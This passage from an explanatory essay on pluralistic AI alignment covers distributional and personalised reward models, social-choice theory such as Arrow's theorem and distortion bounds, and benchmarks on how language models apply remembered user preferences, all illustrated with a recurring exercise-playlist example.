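Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no new data, called distributional preference learning. Like the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on annotators' disagreements, the reward model gives each answer a spread as well as an average. These describe a bell curve of possible scores, with centre m and standard deviation s. When an annotator has chosen A over B, the training penalty is:

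penalty = −log Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The fraction inside the brackets divides the gap between the two centres by the combined spread, so Φ gives the chance that a random value from A's curve is higher than one from B's. Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores.

One pair of answers can't determine the spread, because a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 predicts the same 60% share for A as a gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 2. Comparisons with other answers help. For example, an answer centred on 1 might face two opponents centred on 0 and 2, each with a spread of 0.5. If the answer's own spread is 0.5, it beats the weaker opponent 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its spread is 3, it wins 63% and 37% of the time, respectively. An answer therefore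 gets a wide curve when the strength of its opponents makes little difference to how often it wins.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the method fills in the missing information by assuming a particular kind of curve and assuming that the values of two answers vary independently. Runners and stretchers violate the second assumption, since anyone who loves the fast list dislikes the slow one. All three pairs of playlists split 60–40, and the formula can match these results as closely as you like by giving the fast list a wide curve and the other two very narrow ones. It can match them equally well by giving only the slow list a wide curve, although people disagree equally about the fast and slow lists. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know under what conditions the estimated curves are accurate.

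A wide curve can also come from noise rather than disagreement. If annotators choose at random when a playlist's songs are unfamiliar, that playlist will get a wide curve even though nobody disagrees about it. The method is better suited to finding answers that need a closer look, a use its inventors recommend.

To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate a figure called r²:

r² = (variance of the centres) / (variance of the centres + average of s²)

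An r² near 1 means the request and answer account for most of the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests a larger role for hidden context. On the Anthropic dataset, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The version with ten scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

Both versions detected that the combined data followed two standards, but they gave very different r² values for the same labels. This means no single r² can count as a safe level, and developers should only compare datasets using the same version. The researchers had also made the hidden context unusually strong by relabelling half the data. A dataset in which a few annotators misread the instructions would be a harder test.

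They also used the curves to make a reward model more cautious, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its curve instead of at its average. On requests designed to trick an assistant into doing harm, the ten-score version scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time using the average and 13.4% using the cautious score, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either score, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from the cautious scoring, and using the curves without it gave slightly worse results than the ordinary model.

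Caution works here because the answers on which the two standards disagreed were often harmful. With the playlists, the same rule could penalise the fast and slow lists for being divisive and favour the mixed one, which is nobody's first choice. It could also lead the college chatbot to mention the Pell Grant even less, because students disagree about how useful the information is.

### Strength ratings, extra annotators and reasons

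Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer takes only one more click. It would help separate disagreement from noise in the playlist example if unsure people said "slightly better" and runners and stretchers said "much better". In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences lasted more often than slight ones, which suggests that such ratings can help make this distinction. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers have tried requiring a larger score gap for strong preferences and giving those comparisons more weight in training. The paper warns against treating the scale that such training produces as a measure of annotators' noise, partly because differences in answer length can change it.

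A rating scale also compresses very strong preferences. In the Pell Grant example, including the information raised average utility. But if "much better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, including it scores 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the chatbot still leaves it out. *When Less Is More* (2025) also argues that simple two-way choices can recover a ranking of answers better than graded comparisons.

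Having several annotators judge each pair shows which pairs people disagree about. But labels from five people cost about five times as much as one label, and they don't show why people disagree, because two different people agree 52% of the time in all three playlist populations. If the developer also records an anonymous number for each annotator, almost the same budget can provide the linked choices that Shirali and colleagues need.

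Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, considered relabeling existing datasets too expensive, so they used the language model Llama 3 70B to judge each pair of answers ten times. They converted the votes into a margin from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, with an 8–2 vote giving 0.6. They trained the reward model to score the chosen answer higher by a larger amount when the vote was more lopsided.

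To test the result, three people estimated, for 150 pairs, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs where the request had several correct answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 where it had only one. The gain is small, and the benchmark is three people's guesses about what others would choose. Ten outputs from one language model may also vary in different ways from ten people's choices. If Llama associates exercise with running, all ten votes could go to the fast list, and the margin would then train the reward model to predict that preference with especially high confidence.

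Asking people to explain their choices can help a developer tell a difference in circumstances from one in taste or values. "I need it for stretching" explains a choice in a way that "much better" doesn't. But reasons take time to write and interpret, and someone who picked a playlist at random may still invent one. Separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and safety are easier to process, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that they cost more than simple choices and that developers have to pick the qualities before collecting the data. Ratings for sound quality, variety and length wouldn't show whether someone wanted a playlist for running or stretching.

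A developer can add a written reason to the request, so that the reward model scores the slow list as a response to "an exercise playlist for stretching" rather than to "an exercise playlist". The runner's choices then no longer conflict with the stretcher's. But the assistant can use what it has learned only if it also finds out which activity the next user has in mind.

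## Is there a neutral way to combine people who want different things?

Until an assistant finds out which activity a user has in mind, it has to give runners and stretchers the same response. Even if its developer knew exactly what each playlist is worth to each type of user, the developer would still need a rule for turning those values into one response, and sensible rules give different results.

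| Rule | Response | Worth to a runner | Worth to a stretcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Fast | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximise the average | Mixed | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Do the best for the worst-off type | Mixed | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Match the split | Fast 60% of the time, slow 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

Matching the split is worse for runners than the mixed list and no better for stretchers. It may still sound like the fairest rule, since each type gets its way in proportion to its numbers.

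The two rules that select the mixed list agree only because of these numbers. If 70% of users were runners, the fast list would average 7 and the mixed list 6.8, so the averaging rule would select the fast list. The worst-off rule would still select the mixed list even if only one user in a thousand wanted to stretch. Its result also changes if the developer allows lotteries. Giving the mixed list five times in seven and the slow list otherwise averages about 5.7 for each type, more than the 4 that stretchers get from the mixed list alone.

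Majority rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. The averaging and worst-off rules take this into account, but they rely on comparing one person's utility with another's.

### Arrow's theorem

Voting theorists have long known that no rule has every property people might want. The best-known result is from 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He proved that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

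- **Transitivity:** if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's ranking always determines the group's.

Majority voting can violate transitivity. Suppose a third of users rank three playlists fast, mixed, slow; another third rank them mixed, slow, fast; and the rest, who dislike changes of tempo, rank them slow, fast, mixed. Two thirds then prefer fast to mixed, two thirds prefer mixed to slow, and two thirds prefer slow to fast, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

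The Borda count, which pooled training follows, violates independence instead. When stretchers pretended to prefer the mixed list to the slow one, the mixed list overtook the fast list, even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two lists against each other.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that developers can't combine diverse preferences without imposing value choices. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's conditions don't transfer directly to reward models. The theorem covers rankings of a fixed set of options, while a reward model learns numerical scores from the probabilities of people's choices. Gârbacea uses the theorem as motivation and maintains that its core insight, that no way of combining differing preferences is value-neutral, still applies.

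The difference between rankings and scores matters because Arrow's rules can't use information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. A rule that averages people's utilities meets natural versions of all four conditions if the utilities are known and comparable. Preference data carry only partial information about utilities, so a reward model falls between having only rankings and having known, comparable utilities.

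Gârbacea's conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem, though. The developer in the playlist example knows everyone's utilities and still has to decide whether to favour the majority, the average or the worst-off. But the conclusion applies only where people want different things. All four rules in the table would rank a playlist of real songs above one of made-up titles.

### When training overrules everyone

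A developer who accepts that no rule is neutral could still insist on minimum standards, which social choice theorists call axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) checked reward-model training against two axioms. One is Pareto optimality, the unanimity condition in Arrow's theorem. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if one exists. For the playlists, that ranking would be fast, mixed, slow.

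When every pair appears equally often, a reward model that can give each answer any score ranks answers by their Borda count, so it satisfies the unanimity condition. It can still rank another answer above the one a majority prefers to each alternative. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most people preferred A to both B and C, but B had the highest Borda count.

Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they also have to score answers that nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues therefore study a simple model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features and scores it by a weighted sum of them. They prove that training this model with Bradley-Terry, or with a broad class of other penalties, can violate both axioms. This holds even if everyone provides a complete ranking and each person ranks answers by their own weighted sum of the same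 features.

A version of their construction works for playlists. Each list has a tempo and a sound quality, written as (2, 1) for the fast list, (1, 1) for a medium one and (0, 0) for the slow one. Runners put a weight of 1 on tempo and 2 on quality. Stretchers put −1 on tempo and don't care about quality. If 60% of listeners are runners and the rest are stretchers, they split 60–40 in favour of the faster list in all three pairs, and the weights that best fit those choices are about 0.27 for tempo and 0 for quality.

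Now the assistant writes a new list at (−1, 1), which is slower than the slow list but better recorded. It's worth 1 point more than the slow list to both runners and stretchers. Runners gain 2 from the recording quality and lose 1 from the tempo, while stretchers like the slower tempo. Although both groups prefer the new list, the reward model scores it 0.27 lower than the slow list.

Nobody had compared those two lists, but more data might not fix the problem. In Ge and colleagues' proof, the data include the pair that everyone agrees on, but the two answers are almost identical, so ranking them the wrong way round adds too little to the training penalty to move the weights much. (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, by Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), reports that the proof contains one incorrect value, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.) Swapping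 two nearly identical playlists would hardly matter to anyone, but the practical worry is that the same weights also apply to new answers that differ a lot.

Using a more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that both axioms can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their weights. For weighted sums, they restore Pareto optimality by changing the data so that the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every comparison, but majority consistency can still fail.

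Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that a large group of annotators is unlikely to be unanimous, and suggest treating written principles as the voters instead. If the principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, a violation means that a less helpful and more toxic answer gets the higher score, which would be a clear failure whatever one thinks of majority rule.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both axioms. It gives each answer a Copeland score, the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer with the highest score among those that some set of feature weights could put there while respecting every unanimous preference. With the original three playlists, the fast list beats two others, the mixed list one, and the slow list none. If some set of weights can produce that order, the rule puts the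 fast list first, although the mixed list has the higher average value. No rule could satisfy majority consistency here and also put the list with the highest average value first, so adopting that axiom means choosing between the rules in the table.

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and didn't set out to outperform existing training. Nasipuri and colleagues compared an alternative with Bradley-Terry training on real data with separate labels for each annotator. Their method adjusts individual scores to satisfy the axioms. Those adjustments don't carry over to new answers, so the method also tries to reduce the violations that remain when the adjustments are left out. On a dataset from deliberation exercises, the resulting weighted sum had 16.12% fewer total violations than ordinary training produced.

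### How much average value can a rule lose?

An axiom is either met or broken, so it doesn't show how much worse off a bad rule leaves people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any single policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

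They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. The score gap between two options is k times their difference in utility, where k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At k = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99% of the time, and someone with half that difference in utility chooses A 92% of the time.

If each user makes one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

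(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

however many users take part. At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average. At k = 10 it is about 5.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Take k = 5 and suppose that about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer then averages 0.2 and every other answer 0.08. But the minority's near-certain choices balance the majority's weak ones, so every pair splits 50–50. A developer who sees only those splits can only guess which answer is the special one.

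Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback reaches it. Rather than use a single score, it looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary reward-model training guarantees a distortion no worse than the square of the formula, or about 6.4 at k = 5, if the assistant may move any distance from its starting model. If that distance is capped, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with k, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

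Gölz and colleagues explain the exponential loss with an example of three answers, A, B and C. C appears in most comparisons, but the starting model very rarely gives it. The reward model fits its scores mainly to comparisons with C and gets the order of A and B wrong. The assistant can't give C often without moving too far from the starting model, so it mostly has to choose between A and B.

Both methods do better on the playlists than these worst cases. With the values divided by 10 to fit the 0-to-1 scale and k set to 5, a runner picks the mixed list over the fast one 27% of the time, because her preference is weak, while a stretcher picks it 88% of the time. The mixed list wins 51% of those comparisons and has the best average value, and both methods select it. At k = 10, people choose more reliably, so the fast list wins 54% and both methods select that instead. Its average is only 0.4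 points below the mixed list's 6.4 on the original scale. Distortion describes what losses a developer can rule out, so a bound of 2.5 doesn't mean that users typically lose 60% of the possible value.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach is to use several reward models instead of a single score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the playlists, a reward model with a weight of 0.6 could favour fast music and another with 0.4 could favour slow music. The developer then trains a separate assistant on each reward model.

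Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, even for a single request. But a set whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε, however many annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views without losing much calibration.

They tested a practical version on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, by adding reward models one at a time to correct the errors of those already in the set. Sets of only two to four models came closer to the annotators' votes than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. On a 60–40 split, for example, such a model has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. The comparison isn't very demanding, because an ordinary reward model can also predict 60% for a pair, although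 training on its scores still produces only one assistant.

The method doesn't use data on who made which choice, so it can't distinguish real groups from a population that is unsure. If the population were unsure, the same two reward models would still fit the votes perfectly, but they would represent two groups that didn't exist.

A calibrated set also doesn't determine which assistant should respond to the next user. Halpern and colleagues suggest three options based on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). That paper distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, or reflect a range of human values and perspectives.

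Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An assistant that provides both a fast and a slow list, labelled by activity, gives everyone something worth 10, minus the small effort of choosing. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide where that range ends, and if they set the limit badly, a fringe claim can look as credible as a well-supported one. The approach also suits long answers better than short ones.

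Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully adopts a perspective or attribute when asked, for example when the user adds "for stretching". The developer has to decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones can produce stereotypes. It's also hard to tell whether the model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how organisations make decisions, found that in one domain models could produce similarly accurate outputs while differing greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process. Testing only the outputs could therefore miss which values a model was applying.

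Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a population's survey responses, but it serves individuals poorly, because matching the 60–40 split would give 48% of playlist users the list meant for the other activity.

These forms may not need elaborate systems. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, found that ordinary prompting covered the range of views better than a system that combined a main model with several community-specific ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to produce that range of views directly.

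### Which choices have to be shared?

The averages in the table assume that everyone gets the same response or the same lottery. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tests what happens without that assumption. Its simplest example has two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. The average value is 0.5 under any lottery shared by all users, but 1 when each type gets the answer it values.

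Their method learns from one comparison per user and lets the response depend on which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Roughly, that group got 93% of the value of its best single choice instead of 78%.

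The benefit of grouping users depends on how closely the groups track their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee. When nearly all members of a group share the same favourite, and the assistant is free to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches the ideal value of 1. Grouping playlist users by country would probably help little, while grouping them by planned activity would be enough to determine which playlist they want.

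Some choices have to be the same for everyone, however much the developer knows about each user. A playlist in someone's headphones affects only her, but if a gym plays one over its speakers, the runners and stretchers all hear the same music, so the manager needs one of the rules in the table. A policy on helping people find a former partner's new address also has to apply to everyone, because it would protect nobody if the assistant refused only the users who wanted it to refuse. A default is also shared, but that's because it's what the assistant does before it knows anything about the user.

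Gârbacea draws a similar line. Style, tone, length, format and technical level are suitable for personalising because they mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must stay the same for everyone because they affect other people. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users fall in between and need safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has learned about them.

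Effects on others don't fully explain this division. Someone who asks for a comforting but false account of her own illness may harm only herself, yet Gârbacea would still require accuracy. That is a defensible judgement about what an assistant owes its users, but it goes beyond protecting third parties. Gârbacea proposes setting the boundaries through open deliberation and procedures that let people contest the result. Those procedures would also have to combine the views of people who disagree, so someone would still have to choose a rule for doing so.

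One objection to letting assistants differ is that shared standards make them accountable. If everyone gets the same behaviour, users know what to expect and an auditor can check whether the assistant treats people fairly, which would be much harder with a billion different versions. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, since a system can adapt its style while its commitments to accuracy and safety stay fixed, and adds that today's pooled systems already behave inconsistently.

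The first reply works well for playlists, where an auditor could check that every list contains real songs and suits the stated activity. It's weaker when changing the style can also change the substance. A simpler explanation of a drug's side effects may leave out a rare but serious one, and an auditor would have to test the answers given to many kinds of users to find out who wasn't told. The inconsistency of existing systems doesn't make that testing easier.

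Others argue that pooled preferences work well enough. Hundreds of millions of people use assistants trained this way, and most may be satisfied. On this view, the gains from personalising might not justify its costs and risks. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, and that overall satisfaction doesn't show how badly a system serves people with minority preferences, such as stretchers who always get the fast list.

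The evidence on ordinary requests supports the objection more than this reply implies. Pooling reduced the reward model's accuracy only slightly in Shirali and colleagues' simulation, and information about the participant barely improved predictions in Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP tests personalised tasks, so it doesn't show how much an average request would benefit. Averages can hide a large loss to a few people, though, so pooling may well be good enough for most requests and still be a bad way to handle the exercise playlist.

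Gârbacea goes further and describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody loses. That would be true if the assistant always knew what each user wanted. If it identified the activity correctly 80% of the time and gave the wrong list otherwise, stretchers who used to get the fast list would rise from 0 to 8 on average, but runners would fall from 10 to 8. Below 64% accuracy, giving everyone the mixed list would do better on average.

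## Can a system learn what each user means?

An assistant can give people different playlists only if something in its training distinguishes those people. A personalised reward model does this by making the user, u, an input to the score, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). The same fast list can then score high for the runner and low for the stretcher. The simplest way to build such a model is to train a separate one on each person's choices, but few people will compare enough answers for that. Most methods instead use everyone's choices to learn how people tend to differ, then use a few of each user's own choices to work out where that user fits.

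### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), describe each user by a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers whose meaning nobody sets in advance. Their method works like this:

1. The system takes a few comparisons that one user has already made, each with a request, two answers and the user's choice.
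2. A language model converts each answer, together with its request, into a list of numbers.
3. A network called the encoder combines these lists and the user's choices into an estimate of z. The estimate is a bell curve with a centre and a spread, so it includes how uncertain the system is about this user.
4. The system draws a value of z from that curve.
5. A second network takes z and the numbers for a new answer, and gives the answer a score, r(x, y, z).
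6. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two answers' scores into a prediction of this user's choice.

Suppose z is a single number that, after training, is near +1 for people who choose fast lists and near −1 for people who choose slow ones. If the fast list scores 1.5z and the slow list −1.5z, the gap is 3 for the runner, and the formula predicts that she will choose the fast list 95% of the time and the stretcher will choose it 5% of the time. A comparison between real songs and made-up titles would barely change z, because both users would choose the real songs.

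The two networks train together. At each step, the system picks a user, gives the encoder some of her comparisons, and predicts her choice in another one. The penalty is:

penalty = (average over z of −log P(her choice, given z)) + D

D measures how far her curve for z has moved from a starting curve that all users share. Describing a user in more detail therefore increases the penalty, so training favours detail only where it improves the predictions. Like Shirali and colleagues' correction for disagreement, the method needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but it needs no facts about users, such as their age or country. Distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of scores, can show that people disagree about the fast list, but it can't predict which side a particular user takes.

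Comparisons don't show how much one user cares compared with another, so training can put users' scores on very different scales, which makes it harder to train one assistant to serve them all. To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the data for that user. This is also a Borda count, but it covers only one user's choices, so it keeps her answers in the right order and the runners can no longer outvote the stretchers.

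### Prototypes and written profiles

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each user is a blend of a few typical users, called prototypes. In one version of the method, each prototype is an ideal answer, represented as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. A user's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to that ideal. In a second version, the ideal also depends on the request. The system learns the space and the prototypes from everyone's choices, so for a new user it only has to learn the weights.

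If playlists differed only in tempo, one prototype might be 170 beats per minute and the other 70. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal of 140. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so nobody's ideal can be faster than 170 or slower than 70. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't work for new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest updating the prototypes as such users arrive.

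In return, PAL needs fewer comparisons from each person. For a simple version of the method, Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough users, the number each person must make grows with the number of prototypes. In the best earlier result without prototypes, it grew with the number of features in the representation, which is usually far larger.

Another approach is to describe the user in words. In the doctoral dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) infers which values could have led to a person's past judgments and writes them down as a "value profile". A model then uses the profile to predict the person's other judgments. The profiles keep more than 70% of the predictive information that a model gets from using the past judgments directly. This percentage doesn't measure how often the predictions are right, and if someone's past judgments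 reveal little about them, their profile will also reveal little.

Sorensen also groups people by their profiles. These groups predict judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups, which fits Chen, Zheng and Zhu's finding that demographics didn't help predict PRISM participants' ratings.

A user can read a profile that says "wants to support local musicians" and correct it, which she couldn't do with z. But the profile lists values that *could* explain her choices, and several others might explain them equally well. For example, she may choose local bands simply because she likes how they sound.

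### Large gains, mostly on simulated users

The table gives the share of choices that ordinary and personalised models predicted correctly in the main tests of variational preference learning (VPL) and PAL.

| Test | Who the users were | Ordinary model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | Two simulated users | 95% | 100% (VPL) |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | Two simulated users | 63% | 100% (VPL) |
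| UltraFeedback | Two simulated users | 50% | 75% (VPL) |
| UltraFeedback | Four simulated users | 53% | 61% (VPL) |
| Reddit summaries, known users | Simulated, by summary length | 59% | 93% (PAL) |
| Reddit summaries, new users | Simulated, by summary length | 55% | 92% (PAL) |
| Pick-a-Pic images | Real people | 68% | 71% (PAL) |
| Pick-a-Pic with colour tints | Real images, simulated tastes | 75% | 95% (PAL) |

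Poddar and colleagues simulated all of their users. UltraFeedback is a public dataset that scores answers on several qualities, so the researchers could create one user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one. They removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. On the remaining pairs, a model that ignores the user can't do much better than 50%, because whichever answer it favours is wrong for one of the users. The gain of 25 points is good evidence that the encoder can use a few choices to tell the two users apart. It doesn't show how much VPL would improve predictions on everyday requests, where people often agree. With four users, who agreed on some pairs, the gain was 8 points.

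In the Reddit test, most simulated users preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones. For known users, PAL did only slightly better than an earlier personalised method, which reached 91%. For new users, PAL scored 36 points higher than that method when given ten comparisons from each user. But the earlier method treats every new user as average, so much of PAL's lead comes from using information that the earlier method didn't.

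PAL's advantage was 2.5 points on Pick-a-Pic, which contains real people's choices between two generated images. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, meaning no personalisation, so the 2.5 points may have little to do with differences between people. The large gain returned when they tinted some images and assumed that one group liked red and another liked blue.

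*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including VPL, on three datasets. Only one dataset had real annotators. It used the Reddit summaries again, but with the actual choices of the five people who had judged the most pairs. On this dataset, personalisation made little difference. All but one of the methods performed about equally well. The exception, which looked up a user's past choices and showed them to a language model, performed close to chance. A majority vote matched each annotator's choices on 81% to 87% of pairs, so a personalised model had little left to learn.

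The same kind of summaries produced a gain of 34 points with simulated users and almost none with real annotators. But Chen and colleagues point out that annotators may judge alike because they work under strict guidelines. They may differ more about what they want for themselves.

The other two datasets used simulated users, and the results varied much more. One gave its users opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style, so they disagreed on nearly every pair of answers. The other, from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), has eight good answers to each of 10,402 requests, scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's taste is a weighted mix of those scores. Among 1,000 such users, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the requests. Zollo and colleagues present these users as a demanding test and don't claim that they closely resemble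 people.

When users disagreed strongly, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36%. The most accurate method on all three datasets learned both a description of each user and what users have in common. It beat the second-best method, a separate reward model for each person, by up to 6%. On PersonalLLM, the separate models were well ahead of the remaining methods. However, the separate models could learn from as many as 100,000 comparisons per user, which no real person would provide.

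Average accuracy also doesn't show which users benefit. One of the eight simulated PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed for this user, a separate model worked well, and the method with the best average accuracy worked only partly.

Dong and colleagues then took an existing reward model trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but barely changed with the Reddit summaries. The PersonalLLM users probably didn't prefer unsafe answers, because Zollo and colleagues chose reward models that do well on RewardBench. The extra training may have weakened abilities from the earlier training that the new comparisons rarely tested. Dong and colleagues measured this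 loss only for models trained separately for each user, so it could be smaller for methods that share most of the model between users. Poddar and colleagues hope that personalisation can make assistants safer by letting them decline to answer when z remains too uncertain, but they haven't tested this.

### The runner stretches on Sundays

Suppose a system has learned the runner's taste perfectly. She runs from Monday to Saturday and stretches on Sundays, and each day she types "make me an exercise playlist". If the system uses only her identity, it gives her the fast list every time, which is worth 10 to her on six days and 0 on the seventh, an average of about 8.6. More data from her would reinforce that choice without improving her Sunday playlist. PAL could do worse if it blended the two prototypes in proportion to her week, because her ideal tempo would then be about 156 beats per minute,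 which isn't what she wants on any day.

The score r(x, y, u) therefore can't capture a user's intent, because it accounts for who she is but not for the circumstances of her request. This problem probably isn't limited to people who exercise, since in PRISM the same person's ratings varied between conversations at least as much as lasting tastes differed between people. The Zvuk music service's system adjusts how much a user's history counts, but it wouldn't solve the problem because it gives history heavy weight for sport.

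In VPL, z does not have to describe a person. If the encoder received only comparisons from today's conversation, z could represent what the runner wants today. But she would have to compare several lists before getting the one she asked for. In their tests, Poddar and colleagues assume that users answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and they leave learning from ordinary conversation to future work.

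Many assistants use a simpler form of personalisation: they save notes such as "likes fast techno" and add them to the start of later conversations. The first difficulty is noticing the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the conversations of 100 synthetic users. Each conversation had several versions, so that the same user stated a preference outright in one and only hinted at it in another. Models followed preferences less well when users implied them and when the conversation history was longer. Even a preference that is clearly stated and correctly stored can be wrong for the current request.

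### When does a remembered preference apply?

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in formal messages. They gave ten models stored details of invented users, including five preferences each, such as a liking for jokes, emojis or bold text. The models then wrote to people such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message, keeping only clear cases. For example, bold text was fine for the tax official, but humour wasn't.

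Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences and 86% of the unsuitable ones. For example, one model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" GPT-5.2 distinguished best between the two kinds, applying 87% of the suitable preferences, but it still applied 41% of the unsuitable ones. The smallest model applied 38% of the unsuitable ones, but only because it used fewer preferences overall. Every model could recall all of the preferences when asked, so forgetting wasn't the cause. When Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without explicit reasoning, the reasoning versions applied more preferences of both kinds.

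Telling models to use only appropriate preferences greatly reduced their use of unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of applying unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while its rate for suitable ones fell by only 4 points. GPT-5.2's rate for unsuitable preferences fell from 41% to 22%. Much of the problem, at least in these formal messages, may come from models treating stored preferences as instructions unless told otherwise.

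*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives newer models a harder test. It has 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's stored preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For the playlist, the stored preference might be "likes fast techno". It should guide the answer if the user has just put on her running shoes, but not if her physiotherapist has told her to do nothing but stretch for a week, even though she still likes techno.

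In half of the test, models chose from the same four replies in both situations. In the other half, they wrote their own replies. A model succeeded on a pair of situations only if it responded suitably in both.

| Model | Chose suitable replies | Wrote suitable answers | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
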